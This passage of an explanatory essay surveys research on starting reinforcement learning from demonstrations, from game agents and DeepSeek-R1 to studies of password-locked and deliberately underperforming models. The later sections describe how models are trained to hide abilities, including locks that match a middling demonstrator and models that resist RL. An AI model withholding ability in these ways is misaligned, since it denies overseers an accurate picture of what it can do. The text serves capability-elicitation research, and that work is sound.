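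Minecraft has also become a weaker example of a task that needs demonstrations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learns to predict the consequences of actions and practises on its own predictions. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, with no human data. Making a diamond pickaxe takes further steps, but the near-total failure of RL from random weights evidently came from the method and setting that Baker and colleagues used, and it did not show that every learner needs human play to find diamonds.

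So demonstrations are sometimes unnecessary, and they may sometimes limit how strong a program can become, though it is hard to say how often. AlphaGo Master is the closest comparison to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used handcrafted information about positions and quick playouts, which AlphaGo Zero did not, so the 89–11 result doesn't isolate the effect of human games. The network that lost within a day doesn't test the two-stage remedy either, because it was trained only by imitation, without RL.

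Master beat the strongest professionals 60–0, so even if learning from human games limited its strength, that limit was far above the level of the people who played them. Its record supports the claim that a program can start from demonstrations and greatly surpass them, although another program became even stronger.

### Why Go could do without demonstrations

The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from a move that no human expert would have approved of. It could also play games quickly. Its shorter training run used 4.9 million games and its longer one 29 million. The program had the exact rules, so it could simulate the result of any sequence of moves. If each attempt at a task took a week, 4.9 million attempts would take about 94,000 years one after another. Developers can run many attempts in parallel, but for most real work they can't do so on that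 scale.

Self-play also solves the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. When two beginners play Go, one of them wins, so a program that plays itself gets informative rewards from the first game, and its opponent improves along with it. A language model working on a hard mathematics problem has no such opponent, and neither did the Minecraft agent with random weights.

AlphaStar needed more than opponents of matching strength. Every game had a winner, but two agents that know only ground units can play each other for a very long time without learning to use aircraft. They can also cycle through strategies, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. To prevent this, Vinyals and colleagues trained additional agents to find weaknesses, some in the main agents and others in the whole population of current and past agents. Adding both kinds raised the main agents' rating in the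 smaller experiments from 1,540 to 1,824.

RL may no longer require an exact simulator and reward. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without letting it play Minecraft during training. It first learned from recorded play to predict what happens in the game, which actions the players take and which rewards they receive. It then trained by RL inside these predictions, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its simulator and reward were both approximations, learned from the same kind of data that a warm start requires.

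For the tasks that matter most in elicitation, such as AI safety research, developers have no exact score, no simulator that takes little compute and no natural opponent. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore weak evidence that they could skip demonstrations on these tasks. It is better evidence that they should try not to tie a model too closely to the demonstrations once RL is making progress.

### Programs with no reason to lose

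All of this evidence concerns the second premise. AlphaGo, AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent show that RL can raise a policy far above the level it reached by imitation, and in some cases above the people it imitated. In one respect, these programs had a harder task than a model with a withheld ability, which already knows how to do the task, because they had to discover how to play better.

In another respect, game-playing systems were much easier to train, because they had no goal that conflicted with winning. AlphaGo's network was not holding back better moves. AlphaGo Zero's developers could also force it to explore. During self-play, they mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search could try moves the network considered poor. Noise like this is less useful with a language model, because a long answer made partly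 of random words is usually nonsense.

Games therefore give no support to the third premise, that a model does not hold back ability above the floor. But the Minecraft agent that could not smelt iron shows what a failure might look like. Its reward rose steadily as it learned to collect wood, make tools and build furnaces, and then stopped improving. An agent that deliberately avoided using the furnace could have produced the same curve. For the actual agent, which was not holding back, further imitation fixed the problem by giving RL a better starting point. An agent that was avoiding the furnace on purpose might have imitated the same videos and still never smelted iron in its own attempts during RL, which would have left RL no smelting to reinforce.

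## Reasoning models that start from worked examples

Most language-model tasks lack the opponents and exact simulators that games provide. But in mathematics and programming, a computer can check many answers, which gives RL a reliable reward. A clean test of whether a warm start helps on such tasks would compare two models that differ only in whether they imitated worked examples before RL.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 are the best-known pair of models that come near this. They turn out to differ in several other ways too.

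### R1-Zero and R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek built both models from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero went straight to RL, with rewards for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 went through four stages:

1. Imitation of a few thousand worked examples.
2. RL, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
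3. Imitation of about 800,000 examples, starting again from V3-Base. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples, which DeepSeek sampled from the stage 2 model and filtered for correct answers.
4. RL on a broader mix of tasks, including ordinary requests that other models graded for helpfulness and harmlessness.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the work, gives scores after every stage.

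| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

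After the first stage, the model's AIME score was 19 points lower than R1-Zero's. Guo and colleagues call this a partial degradation in reasoning and attribute it to the small number of examples. The score was lower only in comparison with R1-Zero, because the stage 1 model was trained from V3-Base. V3-Base scored 15.6% when R1-Zero's training began, so imitation raised the score by about 43 points. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of RL raised it further.

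RL in stage 2 then raised the model's AIME score by 15 points, still slightly below R1-Zero's. The finished R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, about half a problem on a test of 30, and Guo and colleagues do not mark the difference as statistically significant. R1's scores remained below R1-Zero's on CNMO, a Chinese olympiad, and on the science questions.

In programming, by contrast, the imitation-trained model was ahead of R1-Zero even before it had any RL, and every later stage extended the lead. According to the supplement to the *DeepSeek-R1* report, R1-Zero solved 17% of the hard LiveCodeBench problems, the stage 1 model 23%, the stage 2 model 30% and R1 34%.

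### Who wrote the worked examples

According to the *DeepSeek-R1* supplement, DeepSeek created the worked examples for R1 by having R1-Zero answer thousands of questions several times each and keeping the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The main purpose was to make R1's reasoning pleasant to read. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and tended to write "we", whereas R1 more often writes "I".

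R1-Zero's scores therefore give a rough measure of the demonstrator's ability. In mathematics, imitation left the model well below that level, even though the examples were correct. After all four stages, R1 was about level with its demonstrator on AIME, below it on CNMO and far above it in programming. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, R1 had a rating of 2,029 and R1-Zero had 1,444.

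The stage 2 model scored 74.0% on AIME. In stage 3, V3-Base scored 78.1% after imitating that model's correct answers, along with other data. The difference is only about one problem, but its direction fits Stastny and Shlegeris's proposal to sample a model many times and imitate only its best work.

### Why the pair is not a clean test

The biggest obstacle to comparing R1 with R1-Zero is that R1's warm start already contains the results of R1-Zero's RL. If R1 had done much better at mathematics, that might have been because it benefited from two long RL runs, one of them passed on through the examples. The comparison also provides little evidence about DeepSeek's hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning limit exploration, because a model wrote the reasoning in the examples and people mostly changed its style.

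The two training runs differed in other ways as well:

- **Computation.** R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours. R1 took 41,000, plus 5,000 to create the examples.
- **Length.** R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer until step 8,200 and up to 65,536 after that, and its performance jumped at the change. R1's first RL stage kept the lower limit.
- **Reward.** Only R1 had the reward for keeping to one language. When DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model, it slightly lowered programming scores and left mathematics about the same.

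Even the model trained with RL alone had already seen some demonstrations. V3-Base learned from web pages, some of which, DeepSeek noticed, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check that RL could work without this help, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. After RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had trained to follow instructions. So models can develop better reasoning through RL without first seeing a reasoning model's output, though this score was far below the 77.9% that V3-Base reached after RL.

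DeepSeek also compared RL with imitation on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of RL alone, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A copy that only imitated the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage scored 72.6%. The result shows that a smaller model can gain a lot by imitating a stronger one. The experiment didn't test the two stages together, because DeepSeek didn't follow the imitation with RL, although it expected that RL could raise the scores substantially.

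DeepSeek had also tried RL alone on two of its smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A warm start seems most useful for models like these, which can't yet make good use of longer reasoning.

### The same order in a video model

*Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same order of stages to a model that solves mazes by generating video. Given a picture of a maze, the model generates a clip of an object, such as a ball, moving to the goal. RL started from a model already trained to imitate clips of solved mazes. During RL, software tracked the object and compared its path with the best one. The reward combined whether the two paths matched exactly, the share of the path completed before the first mistake, and whether the walls had stayed in place.

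The table shows how often the path was exactly right.

| Maze type | Original model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0% | 33.3% | 61.1% |
| Irregular | 0% | 56.9% | 47.9% |
| With traps | 0% | 38.9% | 90.3% |
| Three-dimensional | 0% | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0% | 4.2% | 30.6% |

The original model never produced an exact path, so a reward for exact paths alone would have given RL nothing to reinforce. Imitation also accounted for nearly all of the increase in how often the object reached the goal. On regular mazes, the share of clips in which it arrived rose from 6.9% to 76.4% with imitation, then slipped to 75.0% with RL. RL changed that share by no more than 1.4 points in any maze type and mostly improved the route.

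RL made the model worse at irregular mazes, which have curved paths, although the paper describes the gains as consistent across all maze types. A demonstration that follows the best path also scores the maximum of 100%, so these results can show that RL recovers what imitation missed, but not that it surpasses perfect demonstrations.

### Habits of reasoning count for more than right answers

A worked example contains both an answer and a way of reaching it. The *DeepSeek-R1* report argues that human solutions often make poor examples because they leave out the points where the solver checks a step or reconsiders. R1-Zero learned to do both without examples, but slowly. Words such as "verify", "mistake" and "wait" became five to seven times as common over its training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000.

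Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether such habits determine how much a model gains from RL. They trained two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same RL, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

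They then looked for four habits in the models' reasoning:

- **Verification:** checking a result against what the problem requires.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working.
- **Setting subgoals:** choosing an intermediate number to aim for.
- **Working backwards:** starting from the target and asking what could produce it.

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before any RL. To test whether this was why Qwen improved more during RL, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown attempts that displayed chosen habits, then trained both models to imitate them before RL. Llama improved greatly during RL when the examples included backtracking, and it matched or exceeded Qwen when they included the full set of habits.

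Longer answers did not explain the improvement. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on examples of the same length filled with placeholder text, its score stayed at about 30–35% after RL. Examples with empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it already had.

The most surprising test used only examples that ended in a wrong answer. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. In a failed attempt, a model might compute 30 + 4 = 34, write that this is too high, subtract 3 to get 31, write that this is too low, and stop. The attempt misses the solution, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, but it contains checking and backtracking. After RL, models that had imitated wrong attempts with the right habits did as well as models that had imitated correct ones.

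Those demonstrations scored zero on average, so RL took the model far above their level. This is the easiest standard to beat, since Claude could also solve many of the problems. Still, it shows that the level of the demonstrations can be a poor guide to what RL will reach. RL can build on failed attempts if they contain useful steps, and the reward shows which attempts work.

In the model that had imitated all four habits, RL made backtracking and verification more common, while setting subgoals and working backwards faded. Yet each of the fading habits survived when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. So RL seems to drop a habit when another one in the same model works well enough, which is a small-scale version of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

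Countdown is well suited to learning from failure because most of the arithmetic in a failed attempt is correct, and only the choice of operations is wrong. A wrong medical diagnosis, by contrast, may rest on a false belief about a disease, and a model that imitated the diagnosis could learn that belief. The Countdown examples were also specific to the game, which might limit how well the habits carried over to other tasks. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also tried continuing Llama's general training on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits. Llama then improved during RL about as much as Qwen.

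### Learning when the reward is scarce or unreliable

Countdown answers are trivial to check, but on many tasks developers have few questions with known answers, or the answers they have may be wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied RL under three such conditions: training on as few as eight problems, corrupting some of the answers used for grading, and replacing those answers with signals derived from the models' own outputs.

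When trained on eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got close to its highest training reward after 55 steps. A smaller Qwen model took 170 steps, and a version of that model with extra mathematical pretraining took 302. But Llama improved least on new problems. When each model's reward levelled off, Llama had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 32.1 and 29.7 for the two Qwen models. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing the eight problems.

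Corrupted answers led to a similar failure. Llama's training reward rose along almost the same curve whether the answers were right or mostly wrong, but its performance on new math problems suffered once at least half the answers were wrong. A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed the problem.

Faithfulness separated the models. Rahman and colleagues use the term to mean that a model's intermediate steps support its final answer. Llama often reached correct answers through steps that did not justify them, even though its outputs stayed more diverse than Qwen's throughout training.

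To fix this, Rahman and colleagues trained some versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama to imitate solutions with explicit reasoning, and others to imitate only the final written solutions to the same questions. Imitating explicit reasoning made the steps more faithful, lengthened the period in which reward and real performance rose together, and let the model learn in all three conditions. Imitating only the final solutions failed. Additional pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect of the explicit reasoning but could not replace it.

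They describe explicit reasoning as necessary, but the claim holds only for models without a suitable background from pretraining. Their Qwen models learned mathematics from eight problems without an added imitation stage. But on graph puzzles, which rarely appear in pretraining text, Qwen had the same trouble as Llama.

The contrast between full reasoning and final solutions agrees with the result from Qu and colleagues, whose model got worse at hard mathematics after imitating concise human solutions. It also fits Gandhi and colleagues' findings, although their experiment used examples with wrong answers and the other favored steps that support the answer. The reasoning in a failed Countdown attempt can be sound up to the point where it gets stuck. In both experiments, the model benefited from seeing useful steps.

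This is a difficulty for the two-stage remedy. Tasks such as AI safety research have few reliable rewards, so a model would depend heavily on examples with full reasoning, which are the hardest kind for people to write.

### Demonstrations that take the long way round

RL might improve on the reasoning in a model's training examples by removing what is unnecessary. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) created a controlled test of this using models that have no text tokens. The models receive a question as a picture and answer by drawing on it one frame at a time, so each frame serves as a step of reasoning.

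The demonstrations for four tasks that mix text and drawing contained deliberate detours. In one maze task, they followed a longer path than necessary. In two tasks about painting the correct region, half first marked a wrong region and corrected it in the next frame. In a task about tracing curves and adding up the values along them, half first traced a curve that the question hadn't asked about.

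Chu and colleagues first trained models to imitate these demonstrations, then continued training in three ways with equal computation: more imitation of the same demonstrations, imitation of demonstrations without detours, or learning from the model's own attempts. On these tasks, they counted an answer as correct only if the model reached it in the fewest possible frames. More imitation of the demonstrations with detours helped little, but models that learned from their own attempts stopped taking the detours.

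With 130 million parameters, these models outscored the ones that had switched to detour-free demonstrations, by 43.7% to 35.7% on the curve task and 73.2% to 61.0% on one of the painting tasks. The detour-free demonstrations already used the fewest possible frames, so no model could have found a shorter solution. The models that learned from their own attempts must have made fewer mistakes while carrying out solutions of the same length, although Chu and colleagues infer that they found better solutions by themselves.

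The method used on these four tasks was also simpler than GRPO. Chu and colleagues sampled attempts, kept the successful ones and trained the model to imitate them. In the formula from *DeepSeekMath*, this means giving a successful attempt a coefficient of 1 and a failed one a coefficient of 0.

How fast filtering removes a detour depends on what counts as success. Suppose a direct solution takes six frames, a detour adds two, and the model draws each frame correctly 95% of the time. If any correct final answer counts, 73.5% of direct attempts and 66.3% of attempts with a detour succeed, so one round of filtering would raise the share of direct solutions from 50% to only about 53%. If success requires the fewest frames, the filter removes every detour at once, and the improvement comes more from the scoring rule than from anything the model discovered.

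In three of the tasks, half of the demonstrations had no detour, so the demonstrations already included the better behaviour and the model only had to use it more often. In the maze task, the model comes closer to surpassing the demonstrations, because all of them took longer paths, but a shorter path still consists of the same kinds of moves.

RL can lengthen reasoning as well as shorten it. On evaluating arithmetic expressions, where Chu and colleagues did use GRPO, the 130-million-parameter model's average rose from 3.36 frames to 4.01. It took smaller steps and made fewer errors in each. On word problems, GRPO raised accuracy from 23.7% to 84.6%, while continued imitation with the same computation reached at most 39.0%. The model had begun with good demonstrations on both tasks, so its room to improve came from having imitated them imperfectly.

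These experiments use tiny models and artificial tasks. They are useful because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the demonstrations and could check whether the flaw disappeared.

### How long to imitate

If RL builds on what a model learns by imitation, more imitation might help. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics examples. They compared a copy saved after 2 epochs (passes through the examples) with one saved after 32 and with an undertrained copy.

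| Copy | Training loss | Token entropy | MATH-500, one try | MATH-500, several tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Training for 30 more epochs barely changed the model's accuracy on one try. But token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, fell by 87%, and the share of problems the model could solve in several tries fell by 3.5 percentage points.

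Low entropy is bad for exploration, as a simplified example shows. If the model always chose between two tokens, and the entropies in the table use natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.184 would mean that the less likely token has a probability of about 4.5%. At 0.024, the probability would be about 0.36%. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance that at least one takes the less likely option at a given point would drop from about 52% to 6%. If the better method begins with that token, RL would have far fewer opportunities to reinforce it.

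RL helped the overtrained copy less, both on tasks like those in its training and on unfamiliar ones. During RL, this copy had much larger gradients, which would usually change the weights more, yet its weights changed less and its reward rose less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the long imitation stage, which had moved a small number of weights very far from their original values. RL makes much smaller changes than imitation does, so it was unlikely to move them back.

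Chen and colleagues had proved that coverage can get worse late in imitation while the loss keeps falling. The results from Liu and colleagues look like a practical case of this, though token entropy and coverage are different measures. They are harder to reconcile with Rahman and colleagues' finding that diversity alone does not predict whether a model will learn well from RL. The difference may be because Liu and colleagues compared copies of a single model, while Rahman and colleagues compared different model families. RL needs some variety in a model's outputs to choose from, but that variety helps only if some of the outputs involve sound reasoning.

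No particular number of epochs is right for every model. DeepSeek used two or three for R1's imitation stages, but how much a model learns from an epoch depends on the size of the dataset and of each update. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual measures of imitation, such as loss and accuracy, don't show how well a checkpoint will respond to RL. Developers therefore often have to start RL from several checkpoints and compare the results, which is expensive. For locked models, the imitation stage must also last long enough to stop them holding back.

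### Repairing a model that imitated for too long

Liu and colleagues propose a repair that developers can apply after imitation and before RL. It has two steps. The first takes a weighted average of the overtrained weights and the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{overtrained}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

Setting α = 0.5 halves every change that imitation made to the weights. Liu and colleagues report that this restores most of the lost entropy and keeps much of what the model learned.

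The second step targets the parts of the network most responsible for the overconfidence. Liu and colleagues run the original and overtrained models on the same text and find the tokens where their entropies differ most. They estimate how much each neuron contributed to the overtrained model's preferred token at those points, then restore the original values of the neurons that contributed most. In tests on mathematics and AI-agent tasks, the overtrained models again improved with RL. On unfamiliar tasks, they did better than models whose imitation training had stopped at a moderate point.

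This repair may be riskier for a model that might be withholding an ability. The original weights were harmless in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but in a model like this they cause the withholding that imitation was supposed to correct. Moving halfway back to them could restore the withholding along with the variety. Liu and colleagues did not test such a model, so it would be safer to stop imitation earlier, or at least to measure the model's performance again after the repair.

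### Mixing the two stages

Instead of handing over from imitation to RL at a single point, developers can use both at once. The simplest version adds the two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The number λ sets how strongly the demonstrations keep influencing the model. Keeping that influence may help, since AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent both did much better when RL included a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy.

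Another version puts a demonstration into the group of attempts that GRPO compares. If the model's own 15 attempts all fail and the demonstration succeeds, the demonstration gets an advantage of about +3.9, so the group provides a training signal. This help fades as the model improves. Once all 15 attempts succeed, every reward is the same and the demonstration adds nothing. The demonstration can bring the model up to its level, but anything better has to come from the model's own attempts. A constant imitation loss could hold the model back at that point, because it would keep favoring the demonstrated output over a better one. Gradually reducing λ would avoid this.

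Several research groups have reported that methods mixing imitation with RL beat imitation followed by RL. But according to Liu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Limozin and colleagues found that the results can depend on details of how researchers carry out the imitation stage, and that imitation followed by RL remains a strong competitor when they do it carefully. Some of the apparent benefit of mixing may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly run imitation stage. The evidence from games doesn't settle the question, because the tasks were much longer and agents could easily lose a skill before it earned any reward.

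DeepSeek alternated imitation and RL stages instead of blending them. R1's second imitation stage used correct answers generated by the model after its first RL stage, so the demonstrations improved along with the model. For an ordinary model, repeating this could raise the model's starting performance each round. But if a model deliberately avoided its best method, there would be no examples of that method to select when filtering for correct answers, and each round of imitation would train the model on its own weaker answers.

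## Experiments on models trained to hide an ability

None of the models described so far was avoiding its best method. Locked models are trained to hide an ability, so researchers can use them to test the third premise, that a model does not hold back ability above the floor.

*Password-locked models*, a post from Redwood Research, gives two reasons to study such models. They show how well tests of ability work on a model that performs below its best, and how well an organization could hide what its models can do. Greenblatt and colleagues built on this idea with a large set of experiments, including a small direct test of imitation followed by RL.

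### Building a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues switched these models from weak answers to strong ones by putting a password sentence before and after the question. In 80% of the weak examples they used a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would give strong answers only when it saw the right one.

They locked models on four main tasks.

| Task | Problems | Model with the lock | Source of weak answers | Good demonstrations |
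|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4 |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeekMath 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Correct answers |

For the third task, GPT-4 took a working program, put a mistake into it and explained the mistake. The locked model then had to write its own explanation, which counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to GPT-4's.

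Pythia, a family of small open models, often made no real attempt at these tasks, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained it to imitate the strong answers before using it as the weak model. They wanted to represent a common situation in which people can provide at least poor examples of a task. This choice also affects the RL results, because a poor imitation of good answers is sometimes right by luck.

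In one version of the mathematics task, the locked model solved about 3% of problems without the password and roughly 45% with it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to raise the score without the password by putting up to ten worked examples in the prompt, paraphrasing the password, and using two well-known tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Only text very close to the real password raised the score.

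### How little imitation it takes

On the tasks with long answers, training the model to imitate a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. But the model saw each demonstration many times. When there was only one, Greenblatt and colleagues trained on it for at least 256 passes.

A model can't learn to write other programs from just one, so this is good evidence that the training revealed an ability it already had. The evidence is also much clearer than it is for models whose hidden abilities nobody knows.

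The multiple-choice exams needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorize. The correct letter for a four-option question carries at most two bits, and the locked model already chose it about 35% of the time without the password. A correct program of several hundred tokens distinguishes the strong behavior from the weak one much more clearly.

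Demonstrations from one area also unlocked abilities in others. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from algebra alone worked about as well as 512 from all areas of the subject. When a model had been trained to hide both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped restore the other. This happened even when each area had its own password, though on the exams the effect varied by subject. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that "the right answer" is a more prominent concept in the model than "the right answer in biology".

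Some of these password locks worked poorly, however. When Greenblatt and colleagues gave each difficulty level in mathematics a separate password, the model still scored about 31% without the right one, so there was much less hidden ability to recover.

Another result suggests the locks were somewhat fragile. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a few of the weak model's answers, which should have made no difference, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the recovery may therefore come from further training of any kind disturbing the lock. This explains only a little of the main result, because the effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations and was strongest with four times as many passes as they used for good demonstrations.

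### Demonstrations worse than the model

The locked models had little room to surpass the good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues repeated the imitation stage with answers from Llama 7B, an older general-purpose model that was weaker than the locked models were at full strength.

The locked models beat Llama 7B, much as strong students beat weak supervisors in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, but they often performed far below their full hidden ability. More demonstrations did not close the gap. If demonstrations are often wrong, the model learns to be wrong at about the same rate, however many there are.

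When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in 2024, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that if Claude 3 had been hiding a greater ability, that training might have brought out only part of it.

When the task was explaining mistakes in code, imitating good demonstrations from GPT-4 never brought the locked model up to its performance with the password. The answers it was trained to give with the password came from a model that had been through RL on this task, and that model had become better than it could have by imitating GPT-4's explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used that model's own explanations as demonstrations, the gap closed. Developers facing a real case would not have such demonstrations, because they would have to get them from the ability the model was hiding.

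In both cases, imitation brought the model to a baseline level of performance but left a known amount of its ability hidden, which RL is supposed to recover.

### RL without good demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL directly on the locked models, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their simplest method was expert iteration. In each round, the model attempted 640 problems once each. They kept the best 64 answers, choosing at random among ties, and trained the model to imitate them. Over 50 rounds, the model made 32,000 attempts.

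The outcome depends heavily on the model's initial success rate. If the model starts at 1%, about six of the 640 attempts succeed, so about 10% of the 64 answers it then imitates are correct. If it now succeeds 10% of the time, the next round produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. But if the model starts at one success in 100,000, there is about a 73% chance that all 32,000 attempts fail.

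Greenblatt and colleagues varied the weak model that the locked model imitated, from Pythia 7B down to a program that produced random tokens. On programming and on explaining mistakes, expert iteration and an iterated form of direct preference optimization (DPO) both recovered most of the hidden performance when the weak model was good enough. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In mathematics, a locked model that imitated Pythia 1B rarely found a correct solution, and RL worked less well. When the locked model imitated random tokens, RL had no correct answers to reinforce.

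These successes are a mild form of surpassing the demonstrations, since RL took the model well beyond the weak answers, which stand for the best examples that people could provide. In the first version of the paper, Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that simple RL can often produce better answers than the best available demonstrations, because it builds on a few lucky successes.

The researchers also tried rewards with more than two values, which made learning a little faster. For programming, though, the finer score was GPT-3.5's rating of the code, and performance eventually got worse because the programs it rated highest were not always correct.

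### A few middling demonstrations, then RL

Greenblatt and colleagues report the most direct test of the two-stage remedy in an appendix. They took a locked model whose weak answers came from Pythia 1B and trained it on just 16 answers from a somewhat better model, either Pythia 7B or Stable Zephyr 2B. They stopped after 8 passes in some runs and 64 in others, then applied expert iteration or iterated DPO. For comparison, they also ran RL on the locked model without first training it on the 16 answers.

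The imitation stage was very helpful, often leading to high scores in fewer steps than RL alone. The 16 demonstrations were of middling quality, so imitating them could not teach the model to perform at its ceiling, but it could make correct answers common enough for RL to reinforce.

The experiment doesn't show precisely how far the models surpassed their demonstrators, because Greenblatt and colleagues compared the results with the locked model's scores with and without the password, not with the scores of Pythia 7B or Stable Zephyr. The result supports training on demonstrations first and then by reinforcement, but developers can't use it to predict how much extra ability they will get.

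They also found it best to stop imitating earlier than the validation score suggested. For 16 demonstrations, they usually tried 16, 32 and 64 passes and kept whichever scored best on problems outside the training set. Eight passes is below that range. A developer who tuned the imitation stage by itself would therefore tend to train for too long.

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models can also be trained on demonstrations for too long. The risk is probably greater with 16 examples, since 64 passes over them could make the model reproduce the particular habits and errors in those answers.

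### A model with a middle setting

An ordinary password-locked model has learned two ways of answering, one weak and one strong, so when training moves it away from the weak one, the strong one is the obvious alternative. A model that underperforms to serve its own goals might have more options, such as matching the demonstrations exactly and hiding the rest of its ability, like the chess model that plays at club level.

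Greenblatt and colleagues trained what they call "adversarial" locked models, which have two passwords. With no password, the model gave weak answers. With one password it gave strong answers, and with the other it gave answers like those of a model of intermediate ability. They then removed the passwords and trained the locked model to imitate that intermediate model.

The experiments tested whether imitation would briefly push the score above its final level, which would suggest that the model was showing its strong behavior. With ordinary locked models, this happened only in mathematics with Llama 7B as the demonstrator, and the effect was small. The adversarial models matched the demonstrator's score faster and more closely, and the effect was slightly smaller in them.

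If a model already has a way of performing at the level of the demonstrations, training it to imitate them may simply switch that on. A developer would then see the score rise quickly to that level and stop, with no sign that the model could do better.

This experiment covered the imitation stage. RL would then have good answers to reinforce if the model's answers at that point were sometimes excellent by chance, as they would be for a model that makes scattered mistakes. It would have much less to reinforce if the model deliberately left out its best method every time. Later experiments showed the difference between a weak model and one that avoids success more clearly.

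### Models that resisted RL

Greenblatt and colleagues' models imitated a weaker model, while Jang and colleagues worked with reasoning models that hold back deliberately. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform in some contexts and work normally in others. They used the normal contexts to measure the models' full ability and to confirm that their RL setup worked.

On programming problems, the model passed about 65% of tests when it worked normally and about 20% when it held back. RL doubled or tripled the score of a weakly locked version. A strongly locked version's score stayed flat during training, and it also resisted much better than the weakly locked one under three other RL settings.

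Jang and colleagues restored the ability by training the locked models to imitate answers from Qwen3-4B, a model less than a third of their size. They used only the answers that performed well. After about 80 training steps, the weakly locked model reached the score it had in normal contexts. The strongly locked model did so after about 100.

This result is encouraging for Stastny and Shlegeris's proposal to use the best work of a weaker, trusted model. But selecting good answers improved the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show the large model surpassing what it imitated. Imitation alone had already brought the large model to its full performance, so a later RL stage had nothing left to recover.

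The second experiment used multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant biology and gave the model a search tool. After 10 steps of imitating good examples, accuracy in the context where the model held back rose from 80% to 98%, matching an unlocked model after RL. When the locked model was trained with RL, its accuracy in that context had fallen, even though it learned to use the tool more often. The gains from imitation also carried over to a separate virology test, where the model reached the unlocked model's original level within 60 steps.

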